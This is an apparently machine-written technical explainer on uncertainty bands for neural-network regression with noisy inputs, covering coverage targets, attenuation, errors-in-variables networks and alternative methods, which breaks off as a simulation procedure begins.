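# Do Neural-Network Uncertainty Bands Cover the Ground Truth When Inputs Are Noisy? Measuring Coverage, and Why RMSE Is Not Enough

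## Noisy inputs, uncertainty bands and what a band should cover

A regression network is a neural network that predicts a number from other numbers. For example, a factory that coats metal parts in a heated bath might use one to predict the thickness of each coating from the bath's temperature. The network's input is a thermometer reading, which may be a degree too high or too low, but the coating's growth depends on the real temperature. Along with its prediction, the network gives an uncertainty band, say 42 micrometres plus or minus 3, and an engineer uses the band to decide whether a part can ship.

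Standard methods for computing such a band account for uncertainty in the network's estimate of how thickness depends on temperature, but they treat the thermometer reading as exact. As a result, a band that should contain the true thickness 95% of the time can miss it far more than 5% of the time, even though the network's prediction error looks normal.

Statisticians call this setting errors-in-variables regression and have studied it since at least the 1940s, but neural-network practitioners adopted little of their work. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), which adapts the older methods to networks for use in astronomy, attributes this to network software having developed in fields such as computer vision, where input noise is negligible. Input noise is not negligible in astronomy. For example, astronomers calculate a planet's radius from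 its star's radius and the dip in starlight as the planet crosses the star, so an error in the star's radius carries over to the planet's. *Conformal Prediction for Astronomy Data with Measurement Error* (Giertych, Williams and Ghosh, 2024) addresses the next step, predicting the planet's mass from the uncertain radius.

### The noisy-input model

Two equations describe the situation:

x = ζ + εx

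y = g(ζ) + εy

The **true input** ζ (zeta) is here the real temperature of the bath, which nobody observes. The **noisy input** x is the thermometer reading, which differs from ζ by the input noise εx, a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σx. The physical relation g turns temperature into thickness, so the **ground truth** g(ζ) is the thickness that the real temperature produces. The **label** y is the factory gauge's reading, which differs from g(ζ) by the output noise εy, a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σy. Both errors are normally distributed and independent of each other and of ζ. A training set consists of pairs (x, y) and contains neither ζ nor g(ζ).

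*Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (Martin and Elster, 2021) combined this model with Bayesian deep learning's methods for uncertainty. The final version, *Aleatoric uncertainty for Errors-in-Variables models in deep regression* (2023), kept the model. Martin and Elster both work at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national institute for measurement. Their errors-in-variables (EiV) network treats ζ as unknown in both training and prediction. An ordinary network, which their papers call "non-EiV", uses the single equation y = f(x) + ε, which treats the reading x as if it were equal to ζ.

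In the first equation, readings scatter around the true value, as they do with an imprecise instrument. The literature on radiation and other exposures calls this classical error. In Berkson error, the true values instead scatter around an assigned value. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* gives the example of researchers assigning every member of a group the group's average dose. Setting a bath's thermostat to 80 degrees would also produce Berkson error, because the bath's actual temperature varies around the setting.

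The model also needs a value for σx. If the factory takes several readings of the same bath, their scatter gives an estimate. With only one reading per part, the value has to come from prior knowledge of the instrument. Martin and Elster fix it before training.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the fitted function. Many curves fit a limited number of noisy examples about equally well, and the network learns one of them or an average of several. More training data reduces the range of curves that fit, and in principle enough data can make this uncertainty arbitrarily small.

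Now suppose the factory had unlimited data and knew the average relation between readings and thickness perfectly. If a thermometer with σx of one degree showed 80, the bath's true temperature could still be anywhere from about 78 to 82, so the thickness would be uncertain too. This is *input-noise uncertainty*, which a better thermometer reduces but more training data does not. Its size is Var[g(ζ)|x], the variance of g(ζ) over all true inputs ζ that could have produced the reading x.

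When σx is small and g is smooth, that variance is roughly g′(x)²σx², the squared slope of the function times the variance of the input noise. A one-degree error therefore matters much more where thickness climbs steeply with temperature than where it barely changes. Giertych and colleagues use this approximation to put the errors of different observations on a common scale. *Development of an uncertainty-aware equation of state for gold* (2025), a Lawrence Livermore project that fits a material law to uncertain measurements, also treats input uncertainty as an additional variance on top of the output noise. The approximation breaks down at a peak or a trough, where the slope is zero. For g(ζ) = ζ² and a reading of exactly 0, the formula gives no uncertainty, but with σx = 0.1 the true standard deviation is about 0.014.

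*Output-noise uncertainty* comes from the gauge and has variance σy². Machine-learning papers use the word "aleatoric" for uncertainty that more data cannot remove, and in regression they have mostly applied it to output noise. Martin and Elster argued that input noise is also aleatoric but affects a prediction differently. The *total uncertainty* is the sum of the epistemic, input-noise and output-noise variances, and it describes the spread to expect in a new label.

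The output-noise variance can be estimated from the residuals of the fit, but the epistemic variance needs another method, because a trained network normally gives one output per input. One such method uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. The same input passes through the network many times with different units switched off. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the epistemic variance. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout, and Martin and Elster use it in their experiments.

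The main alternative is an ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks, five by default, on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different example order. The variance of the networks' predictions is the epistemic variance.

Both spreads are approximations, and Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) criticize both in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*. They argue that the size of the dropout spread depends only on the dropout rate, so one cannot correct it just in the region where it is wrong. They also argue that the members of an ensemble are all trained on the same data, so the spread of their predictions leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having collected this data set and not another. Neither spread accounts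 for the thermometer's noise, because every pass and every member receives the same x and only the weights vary.

### Bands, coverage and RMSE

A **band** is the prediction plus or minus 1.96 times a stated standard deviation. The factor comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. That 95% is the band's **nominal level**, the share of cases it should cover if the standard deviation is right and the errors are roughly normal.

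**Coverage** is the fraction of cases in which the target lies inside the band. If 70 of 100 targets do, coverage is 70%, whatever the nominal level. This number is meaningless unless the target is named, because the same band can usually contain the ground truth but only occasionally the label. Coverage also depends on which cases are counted. Pointwise coverage holds one true input fixed and lets the reading vary, while average coverage is taken over many true inputs. Average coverage can be 95% even if coverage is 99% where the function is flat and 80% where it is steep.

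Regression networks are usually scored by root-mean-squared error (**RMSE**), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label. RMSE uses only the centre of each band, so two networks with identical predictions have the same RMSE even if one gives bands ten times as wide. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues accordingly treat accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty separately.

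Statisticians attach two different meanings to the 95%. For a confidence interval, it describes how often the procedure succeeds. In the version that Sluijterman and colleagues give for networks, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, from sampling the data through training to constructing the interval, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true function value. This probability applies before the data are seen. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the term "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding afterwards that the one interval in hand has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

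A 95% Bayesian credible interval can be read as containing the target with probability 95%, given the data, the model and the prior assumptions. That probability depends on the model, so a Bayesian network that treats x as exact will produce an interval that leaves out the noise in x. Researchers therefore commonly check Bayesian bands the same way they check confidence intervals, by counting how often the bands contain the target and comparing that fraction with the stated 95%.

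### Four things a band can cover

With exact inputs a band has two possible targets, the value of the function and a new observation. Sluijterman and colleagues define their intervals along that line, with a confidence interval for the function and a prediction interval for the new observation. Noise in the input splits "the value of the function" into three quantities that coincide only when ζ and x are equal. For a thermometer reading of 80 degrees, the possible targets are these:

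| Target | In the coating example | Variances that belong in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth, g(ζ) | The thickness that the bath's real temperature produces | Epistemic and input noise |
| Function at the measured input, g(x) | The thickness that a bath at exactly 80 degrees would produce | Epistemic |
| Average outcome given the measurement, E[y\|x] | The mean recorded thickness of all parts whose reading was 80 | Epistemic |
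| New label, y | The gauge's record for the next part | Epistemic, input noise and output noise |

The engineer who ships the part wants g(ζ), because the part's wear depends on its coating, and the coating depends on the real temperature. Martin and Elster take g(ζ) to be what people usually want when inputs are noisy. This seems right for anything like a measurement, where the reading is only a way to learn about the underlying quantity.

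Someone who wants the curve itself needs g(x). For example, a chemist comparing two bath recipes at exactly 80 degrees wants to know how thickness depends on temperature, so the thermometer's reading is irrelevant. The band then needs to cover only uncertainty about the function, but it is hard to centre correctly because an ordinary network does not generally learn g.

As data accumulate, a network that minimises squared error approaches E[y|x], the average label for each reading x. The output noise averages out, so E[y|x] equals the average of g(ζ) over the true inputs ζ that could have produced x. This average can differ from g(x) for two reasons.

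E[y|x] depends on the spread of the true inputs. An unusually high reading is more likely to come from a moderately high temperature and an upward error than from an extreme temperature and a downward error. If the true input ζ is normally distributed with a standard deviation twice that of the input noise, and g is a straight line, then E[y|x] is also a straight line, with 80% of g's slope. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* notes that errors in radiation doses often, but not always, cause the same flattening.

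The other reason is curvature, because averaging a curved function over a range of inputs smooths out its bends. One of Martin and Elster's simulated functions contains the wave sin(4πζ), with σx = 0.04. Away from the ends of the input range, averaging reduces the wave's amplitude by about 12%. More data does not correct this. It shrinks an ordinary network's epistemic band around E[y|x], so the band eventually excludes g(x) wherever the two differ.

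E[y|x] is still a sensible target. A purchasing department that orders coating material for thousands of parts cares about the mean thickness at a given reading, since individual deviations cancel over the batch. For that purpose an ordinary network with an epistemic band is the right tool, and correcting for input noise would do harm. But E[y|x] depends on the thermometer and the mix of temperatures. A more precise thermometer would change the mean thickness at a reading of 80, even though the chemistry stayed the same. For prediction models in general, *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* distinguishes error in the inputs from the separate problem of measuring them differently in training and in use, which has its own effects on performance.

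The last target a band might cover is the new label. An inspector who is about to measure the next part and wants to know which readings would be surprising needs a band that includes all three variances. As Giertych and colleagues recount, Dennis Lindley showed in 1947 that the usual prediction interval from simple linear regression suits the observed outcome even with noisy inputs, provided the distributions of the inputs and of their errors stay the same between fitting and prediction. This works because the residuals of the fit already contain the effect of the input noise. The scatter of labels around the average for a given reading has variance Var[g(ζ)|x] + σy², and a method that estimates "the noise" from residuals captures both terms without modeling them separately.

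### Why output noise stays out of a band for the ground truth

Write f̂(x) for the network's prediction. Its distance from the ground truth has two parts:

g(ζ) − f̂(x) = (E[g(ζ)|x] − f̂(x)) + (g(ζ) − E[g(ζ)|x])

The first bracket is the network's error in learning the average outcome, which epistemic uncertainty should describe. The second is the difference between this bath's outcome and the average outcome of baths with the same reading, which comes from input noise. For a new label, the distance is y − f̂(x). Since y = g(ζ) + εy, this is the same two brackets plus εy.

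So the gauge's error on the new part affects the second distance but not the first, because measuring the part doesn't change its thickness. Gauge errors in the old training labels did shift the fitted curve, but the epistemic variance already includes that effect. Martin and Elster call it "inappropriate" to add σy² to the uncertainty when the target is the value of the regression function.

A cautious engineer might add the gauge's noise anyway, reasoning that a band that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. The band would then cover the ground truth more often than its nominal level, and its width would depend largely on the quality of the gauge. A poorer gauge would widen the band even if the coatings and the thermometer stayed the same.

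This choice is harder with an ordinary network, because its single noise term combines noise from the thermometer and the gauge. Martin and Elster's training procedure periodically sets that term, σy, to the RMSE on the training data, so it includes whatever noise the thermometer contributed. If the engineer keeps the term, the band suits the labels but is too wide for the ground truth. If the engineer drops it, as the argument above recommends, the band loses the input noise too and is too narrow, because only the epistemic part remains. The practical reason to use an EiV network is that it has a separate term for each source, so the engineer can keep the thermometer's noise and drop the gauge's.

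Output noise does not work as a stand-in for input noise either. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty*, prove this for a linear function. In their set-up the outcome Y comes from a perturbed input, Y = f(X + εX) + ε, and the target is f(X). They put an interval of ±1.96σ around Y, where σ is the standard deviation of the output noise alone. If the input error contributes a variance v to the outcome, the interval contains f(X) with probability

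2Φ(1.96 σ / √(σ² + v)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is below 95% whenever v is greater than zero. When the input error contributes as much variance as the output noise, it comes to about 83%. Their interval sits around an observed outcome and not around a network's prediction, so the formula does not carry over directly to a network's band, but the cause of the shortfall is the same: the error has a component for which the width makes no allowance.

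However, whether εy belongs in the band depends on what it stands for. In the coating example, it is gauge error. In astronomy, planets of the same radius differ in mass, so Giertych and colleagues split the output noise into real scatter between planets and error in measuring the mass. A band for the actual mass of one planet, rather than the value of the curve at its radius, has to include the real scatter but not the measurement error, because the target is then g(ζ) plus the scatter. As before, a variance belongs in the band if it moves the target relative to the prediction.

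### The running example

For example, in Martin and Elster's simplest simulated data set, the function is g(ζ) = ζ, so the ground truth equals the true input. The true inputs are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the input noise has σx = 0.1, and the output noise has σy = 0.2. Of the 500 points, 400 are used for training and 100 for testing.

The example adds to these values an assumed epistemic standard deviation of 0.02, the same everywhere. This figure is not from their paper, but it is realistic. A straight line fitted to 400 such points would have a standard error of about 0.011 in the middle of the range and 0.022 at the ends. A network is more flexible, so its standard error would normally be somewhat larger.

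Since the slope of g is 1, the input noise passes through to the output at full strength. Away from the ends of the range the three variances are:

- epistemic: 0.02² = 0.0004
- input noise: 0.1² = 0.01
- output noise: 0.2² = 0.04

The input-noise variance is 25 times the epistemic variance, and the output-noise variance is four times the input-noise variance.

Suppose the true input is 0.2 and the instrument shows 0.3. The ground truth, g(ζ), is 0.2. The function at the measured input, g(x), is 0.3. E[y|x] is also 0.3, because in the middle of the range a reading is as likely to be too high as too low. The label might be 0.45 or 0.05. A well-trained network, ordinary or EiV, will predict close to 0.3, and the band around that prediction must include 0.2 to cover the ground truth.

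Near the ends of the input range, g(x) and E[y|x] diverge. A reading of exactly 1 can only come from a true input of 1 or less, so the true inputs that produce it average about 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of 0.1. Noise also produces readings above 1, although no true input lies there.

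## Computing bands with and without input noise

### What an ordinary network learns from noisy inputs

An ordinary network learns E[g(ζ)|x], the average outcome for each reading, and not g itself. When g is a straight line, a little algebra shows how far apart the two are. Suppose g(ζ) = βζ, with every quantity measured from its mean. Least squares gives a fitted slope equal to the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The two errors are independent of ζ and of each other, so they drop out of the covariance, which is β var(ζ). The input noise stays in the variance of x, which is var(ζ) + σx². The fitted slope is therefore

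β × var(ζ) / (var(ζ) + σx²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. In the running example, the true inputs have variance 1/3 and σx² is 0.01, so the factor is 0.97. If the true inputs had a standard deviation of 0.3, the same thermometer would give a factor of 0.09/0.10 = 0.90, because noise would make up a larger share of the spread in the readings. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives the factor for astronomers and estimates that attenuation starts to matter when the spread of the true inputs is about ten times the input noise. The slope is halved when the noise is as large as that spread.

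Neither the sample size nor σy appears in the formula. More data and less noisy labels make the fitted slope more precise, but it still converges to 0.90β instead of β.

A flexible model does no better than linear regression. The follow-up, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, tests a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 training points around the line y = 2x. The slope of its predictions against the true outcomes followed the formula for linear regression, at about 0.9 when the spread of the true inputs was three times the noise and about 0.5 when the two were equal. Changing how strongly large weights were penalized made no difference. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related result for control variables, which a model includes only to separate their influence from that of another input. When the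 controls were noisy, increasing the sample size reduced the bias only to a plateau.

For a curved function, let μ be the mean and τ² the variance of the true inputs that could have produced x. If τ² is small,

E[g(ζ)|x] ≈ g(μ) + ½ g″(μ) τ²

The first term contains the attenuation, because μ lies closer than x to where the true inputs are concentrated. The second term comes from curvature and lowers peaks, where g″ is negative, and raises troughs. For g(ζ) = ζ² and σx = 0.1, an ordinary network learns a parabola that is 0.01 too high, except near the ends of the data.

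The 0.97 in the running example is an average over the whole range. In the middle of the range, μ equals x, and a flexible network learns a slope of 1. All the shrinkage happens near the ends, where a reading of 0.9 comes on average from a true input of 0.87, and a reading of 1.2 from a true input of 0.96.

### The ordinary band

An ordinary network's band for the function reflects only the epistemic variance, which is estimated with dropout or an ensemble. In the running example, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.02, so a reading of 0.3 gives a band from 0.26 to 0.34, well above the true value of 0.2.

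A theorem in *DnNP* (2026), which adapts a type of network called a neural process to noisy inputs, gives a lower bound on the error from ignoring input noise when the target is a new label. The bound applies to a model that treats x as exact and gives labels the variance σy². Let r be the correct variance of the labels at a given reading divided by σy². Then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct label distribution and the model's, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at least ½(r − 1 − log r). In the running example, r is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, so the bound is only 0.013.

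Even that small gap depends on the model keeping its variance at σy². An ordinary network that estimates its noise from residuals reaches 0.05 on its own, and the gap disappears in this example. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against using ordinary networks to predict labels.

### Training an errors-in-variables network

Martin and Elster's EiV network replaces the single reading with several guesses at the true input. For each training pair (x, y), the procedure is:

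1. Draw L candidate true inputs, ζ1 to ζL, from N(x, σx²), the normal distribution with mean x and variance σx².
2. Switch off a random selection of the network's units. This amounts to drawing one set of network parameters, θ.
3. Pass every candidate through the network with these parameters. For each output fθ(ζl), compute the likelihood of the label, p(y | fθ(ζl), σy²), which is highest when the output equals y.
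4. Average the L likelihoods and take the logarithm.

The loss for this pair is

−log[ (1/L) Σl p(y | fθ(ζl), σy²) ] + a penalty on large weights

The penalty comes from variational inference, which replaces the intractable distribution over parameters with a simpler one, here the one dropout produces. All L candidates for a training pair have to be evaluated with the same θ, because the average in step 4 stands for the likelihood of the label under one network. Standard dropout code normally gives each candidate its own random selection of units, so a programmer has to override it.

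The loss takes the logarithm of the average over the candidates, so it is enough for the network to match the label at some of them. If the loss averaged the logarithms instead, it would be the average squared error over the candidates, apart from constants, and the network would have to match the label at every candidate.

For example, suppose the reading is 0.3, the label is 0.05, σy = 0.2, and the network currently computes fθ(ζ) = ζ. The five candidates for the true input are 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. When the network updates its parameters, the candidate closest to the label, 0.15, receives 37% of the weight, and the candidate at 0.45 receives 6%. With the logarithm outside, each would receive 20%. The label thus helps locate the true input during training, but there is no label at prediction time, so all candidates count equally.

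With L = 1 the order makes no difference, and the method reduces to noise augmentation, the common practice of adding fresh random noise to the inputs in each round of training. For a straight line fitted with squared error, augmentation makes attenuation worse, because it adds noise to inputs that are already noisy. The attenuation factor becomes var(ζ)/(var(ζ) + 2σx²), which is 0.82 instead of 0.90 when the true inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3. This contradicts *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, which argues that augmentation leaves attenuation unchanged.

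As L grows, this extra shrinkage disappears but the original attenuation remains. For a line with slope b, averaging the likelihood over all possible candidates gives the label a normal distribution with mean bx and variance b²σx² + σy². The mean is the same as in ordinary regression, so the best-fitting slope is still 0.90β.

Smoothing from curvature, by contrast, need not flatten fθ. Away from the ends of evenly spread data, N(x, σx²) is the correct distribution of the true input, so the network fits the labels best when fθ equals g. With Martin and Elster's wave sin(4πζ), fθ can in principle keep the wave's full height, even though averaging the labels at each reading gives a wave with 12% less height. Recovering the full wave takes a lot of data, because many different functions look alike after input noise smooths them.

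Martin and Elster used L = 5, which roughly doubled training time in their first version. Training on their largest simulated problem, with 100,000 data points, took about an hour on one graphics card instead of half an hour.

### From draws to a band

To make a prediction, the trained EiV network again draws L candidates from N(x, σx²), along with K sets of parameters from dropout. Passing each candidate through the network with each set of parameters gives L × K outputs. Their mean is the prediction m(x), and their standard deviation is u(x). The band for the ground truth is m(x) ± 1.96u(x).

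The variance u² contains two kinds of uncertainty, and the law of total variance separates them. Write f̄(ζ) for the average of fθ(ζ) over the parameter draws, with the candidate ζ held fixed. Any single output differs from m(x) by

fθ(ζ) − m(x) = (fθ(ζ) − f̄(ζ)) + (f̄(ζ) − m(x))

Squaring both sides and averaging over all draws gives the two squared brackets and a cross term. For any fixed ζ the first bracket averages to zero over θ, while the second does not depend on θ, so the cross term vanishes. This leaves

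u(x)² = Eζ[Varθ fθ(ζ)] + Varζ[f̄(ζ)]

The first term is the epistemic variance, averaged over the candidates. The second is the input-noise variance, which measures how much the average network's output varies across the candidates. If σx is zero, all candidates equal x, so the second term is zero and u is the ordinary network's epistemic standard deviation.

In the running example fθ has a slope of about 1, so candidates with a standard deviation of 0.1 produce outputs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

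u² = 0.02² + 0.1² = 0.0104

and u = 0.102. For the reading of 0.3 the band runs from 0.10 to 0.50 and contains the true value of 0.2. It is five times as wide as the ordinary band, and almost all of the difference comes from the thermometer.

Anyone who programs this from the papers should know that both versions misprint the formula for u. The printed version is

u = 1/(LK − 1) × √Σ(mlk − m)²

where mlk is the output for candidate l and parameter draw k. The factor 1/(LK − 1) belongs inside the square root:

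u = √[ Σ(mlk − m)² / (LK − 1) ]

With 5 candidates and 100 parameter draws, the printed formula makes u too small by a factor of √499, or about 22, so the running example's 0.102 would become 0.005. The error is almost certainly only in the text, since bands that narrow could not have reached the coverage that Martin and Elster report.

The variance for a band around a new label must include both u² and σy². In the running example, their sum is 0.0504, which gives a standard deviation of 0.224. However, the final version takes σy from the training RMSE, so σy already includes the input noise. Adding σy² to u² counts that noise twice and makes the label band about 9% too wide in this example. The band for the ground truth does not use σy, so it does not have this problem.

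### Why the network cannot learn σx by itself

Martin and Elster tried learning σx along with the network's other parameters, but training pushed σx towards zero, which turns the EiV network back into an ordinary one.

The straight-line case shows why the data do so little to keep σx from shrinking to zero. Under the model, the labels at a reading x have variance b²σx² + σy², and training determines only the sum. With a slope of 1, an input-noise variance of 0.01 and an output-noise variance of 0.04 fit the labels exactly as well as 0 and 0.05. A small L probably favors zero input noise, because the loss is higher on average with a few random candidates than with the exact integral. Martin and Elster point to another cause in the maximum-likelihood version of the model. If every estimated true input equals its reading, and no reading occurs twice with different labels, the likelihood grows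 without limit as σx shrinks.

Their first version therefore ties the two noise levels together:

σx = δ × σy

The constant δ, called the Deming factor, stays fixed while the network learns σy, so a user needs to know only how noisy the inputs are relative to the outputs. When δ = 0, the model is an ordinary network. As δ increases, input noise accounts for more of the scatter in the model, and the learned σy falls.

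The right δ is slightly smaller than the ratio of the two noise levels, σx/σy, because the learned σy also includes some of the network's misfit. In one simulation with σx = 0.07 and σy = 0.30, the true ratio was 0.23, and Martin and Elster chose δ = 0.20 to allow for this. They also found that training worked better in stages. For the first 300 of 1,000 passes through the data, they set δ = 0 and trained only the network's weights. They then raised δ to its full value over the next 20 passes and kept it there for the rest.

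The final version drops δ and fixes σx directly, which is simpler when the instrument's precision is known from a data sheet or calibration. In both versions, the width of the band depends on a number that the user supplies. When epistemic uncertainty is small, doubling σx roughly doubles its width.

A network can sometimes learn σx if it has more information. *DnNP* trains on thousands of related data sets and uses an explicit prior for the true inputs. In its simulations, the learned noise level rose with the real one but was slightly too high. Predictions also changed little when the assumed σx was wrong by up to a factor of two, with an RMSE between 0.36 and 0.41, but RMSE does not measure whether the bands still had the right width.

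### The prior on the true input

Drawing candidates from N(x, σx²) amounts to a flat prior, under which every true input was equally plausible before the thermometer gave its reading. Martin and Elster use the flat prior in all their experiments, but they also give the formula for a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation λ. With

k = λ² / (λ² + σx²)

the candidates then come from a normal distribution with mean kx and variance kσx². If λ matches the real spread of the true inputs, k is the attenuation factor from the start of this section.

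The choice makes a difference when the true inputs are not evenly spread. Suppose they are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, σx is 0.1, g(ζ) = ζ and the training set is very large, so that epistemic uncertainty is negligible:

| | Flat prior | Normal prior with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the learned function fθ | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Prediction m(x) | 0.90x | 0.90x |
| Standard deviation u | 0.090 | 0.095 |
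| Average coverage of the ground truth | 93.7% | 95% |

Both priors give the same predictions, but only the normal prior recovers g. The flat prior's band is slightly too narrow because it multiplies the noise by the attenuated slope. Coverage drops only a little at this noise level, but it would fall to 83% if the input noise were as large as the spread of the true inputs.

The flat prior is also wrong near the ends of a bounded range. At a reading of 1 in the running example, half the candidates lie above 1, where there are no true inputs, so the network has to bend its function beyond the end of the data to fit the labels. The width of the band then depends on how the function happens to bend rather than on the actual standard deviation of 0.06. For inputs with known limits, *DnNP* gives a better distribution for the candidates, a normal distribution cut off at the limits.

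A user can estimate λ from the readings, because var(ζ) = var(x) − σx². However, an informative prior ties the band to one population of inputs. If the factory switches to a hotter process, the old λ and center will pull the candidates towards temperatures that no longer occur.

### How many draws a band needs

Martin and Elster use 5 candidates and 100 parameter draws for prediction, which gives 500 outputs. In the algorithm as printed, all 100 versions of the network receive the same 5 candidates. When epistemic uncertainty is negligible, every version gives the same answers, so the 500 outputs contain only five different values.

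The average of five candidates differs from x by a random amount with standard deviation σx/√5, so the band is off-center. The standard deviation of five values is unreliable and sometimes far too small. Dividing by 499 when there are effectively four degrees of freedom also makes it about 10% too small.

For a function with slope 1 it is possible to calculate the result exactly. The distance from the center of the band to the ground truth has variance σx²(1 + 1/L). Divided by its estimated standard deviation, it follows a t distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom, a relative of the normal distribution with heavier tails. When K is large, coverage is the probability that such a variable lies within

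± 1.96 × √[(L − 1)/(L + 1)]

For L = 5 the limits are ±1.60, and a t variable with 4 degrees of freedom falls between them 82% of the time:

| Shared candidates, L | Coverage of a nominal 95% band |
|---|---|
| 5 | 82% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 94.5% |

These figures are for the worst case. The shortfall is smaller when epistemic uncertainty makes up more of u, because the 100 parameter draws then contribute information.

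Drawing five new candidates for each parameter draw returns coverage to about 95%. The network still makes 500 passes, but each uses a different input. The shared grid's one advantage is that it makes the variance split easy to compute. Averaging over the parameter draws for each candidate gives f̄(ζ), and the variance of those averages is the input-noise part. To report the two parts separately, one can keep the grid and increase L to about 100.

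### Other methods for noisy inputs

Statisticians have many corrections for noisy inputs but have studied them mostly in linear and generalized linear models. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) points to a lack of research on using these corrections with flexible curves and compares several of them in a blinded simulation.

For networks, the closest relative of the EiV method is LatentNN, from *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*. Instead of averaging over candidates, it estimates one true input for every training point. Each estimate starts at the reading and then moves during training, along with the weights, to minimize

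Σ (y − f(ζ̂))²/σy² + Σ (x − ζ̂)²/σx²

where ζ̂ is the estimated true input. The first term pulls ζ̂ towards a value that explains the label, and the second keeps it near the reading. Martin and Elster mention a similar scheme by Van Gorp, Schoukens and Pintelon from 2000, which needed precautions against overfitting. LatentNN uses weight decay for this purpose.

In tests with one input, LatentNN removed the attenuation on average even when the noise equalled the spread of the true inputs. With three correlated inputs at that noise level, it restored the slope only to about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary network. The method adds one parameter per input and training point. For 50,000 stars with 100 spectral measurements each, it adds 5 million parameters, which fit easily on one graphics card.

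Unlike the EiV network, LatentNN is designed to recover g, so for a new reading x it predicts roughly g(x). With g(ζ) = ζ and true inputs with a standard deviation of 0.3, its errors against the ground truth have a standard deviation of 0.100, compared with 0.095 for the attenuated prediction 0.9x. The correction therefore makes predictions slightly worse on average, but it removes the bias at extreme inputs. At a true input of 0.6, the attenuated prediction averages 0.54 and the corrected one 0.6, so an astronomer searching for the rarest stars will want the correction. LatentNN doesn't produce a band. To get one, a user would have to pass draws from N(x, σx²) through the corrected network and add an epistemic variance.

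*DnNP* trains a second network, a denoiser, which turns each reading into a distribution over true inputs. The main network then uses samples from this distribution. In a test on air-quality sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts, its RMSE was up to 30% lower than that of a standard neural process. The treatment of input noise probably doesn't explain all of this reduction, because the sensors are precise, to within 0.2°C for temperature, and the denoiser changed the readings only slightly.

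An image-completion test in the same paper, in which the noise shifted pixel positions, raises the same doubt more strongly. The standard model's RMSE was 0.141 without noise and 0.243 at the lowest noise setting, where the average shift was only 0.02 pixels. The RMSE then hardly changed as the noise increased 500-fold. A shift of 0.02 pixels should be harmless, so something other than input noise probably made the standard model less accurate.

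Another approach gives the noise level to the network as an extra input. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) built networks that take the mean and standard deviation of each input, and combined them with several methods for epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles and Flipout, which randomly perturbs the weights, responded properly to the input uncertainty, but some other methods did not. With this approach, the network has to learn how to use the standard deviation, whereas the EiV network represents the uncertainty directly through its candidates.

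Two older Bayesian methods treat the true inputs as unknowns and account for them more fully, but they require much more computation. In 1999 Wright used a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best set of parameters. It requires inverting a matrix with one row and column per parameter, so a network with a million weights needs a matrix with a trillion entries. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples possible parameters and true inputs step by step, and can in principle approximate the exact answer as closely as desired. Martin and Elster consider both methods too computationally demanding for most modern networks. For a small network and a few hundred data points, Markov chain Monte Carlo is still worth considering, if only to check a faster method.

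Gaussian processes predict an outcome from the outcomes at nearby inputs, without using weights. A function called a kernel defines which inputs count as near. McHutchon and Rasmussen's 2011 method adds the squared slope of the fitted curve, multiplied by σx², to the noise variance at each training point, so points on steep parts of the curve count for less. The method is simple, but it relies on the same slope approximation that fails at peaks and troughs. The computing time of a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of data points.

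The Wasserstein-type Gaussian processes that Luo and colleagues published in March 2026 treat each input as a probability distribution instead of a point. The kernel depends on the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The method needs neither random draws nor the unknown true inputs. However, when all readings have the same normal error, the distributions differ only in their position, and the distance between them equals the distance between the readings. In the running example, the model would therefore be an ordinary Gaussian process, with no allowance for the thermometer's error. The method can help only when some inputs are noisier than others, or when repeated readings give each input its own distribution.

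Another option is to simulate the noise. In *Simulation-Based Inference with Convolutional Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Noisy Data*, Vashistha, Phillips and colleagues (2026) generate clean data from a candidate model, add noise from the known error distribution, and adjust the model until the simulated data resemble the observed data. Unlike many older corrections, this method allows errors that are not normal and whose size varies from one observation to the next. But the user has to specify a parametric model for the clean data, including the distribution of the true inputs. The paper's regression examples also have only one or two inputs.

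## Measuring coverage in a simulation, step by step

Counting how often a band contains the ground truth requires knowing the ground truth, which a real data set with noisy inputs doesn't include. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses g and generates the noise, so the true thickness of every imaginary coating is known.

### The procedure

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, proposed a simulation protocol for networks with exact inputs. The steps below adapt it to noisy ones:

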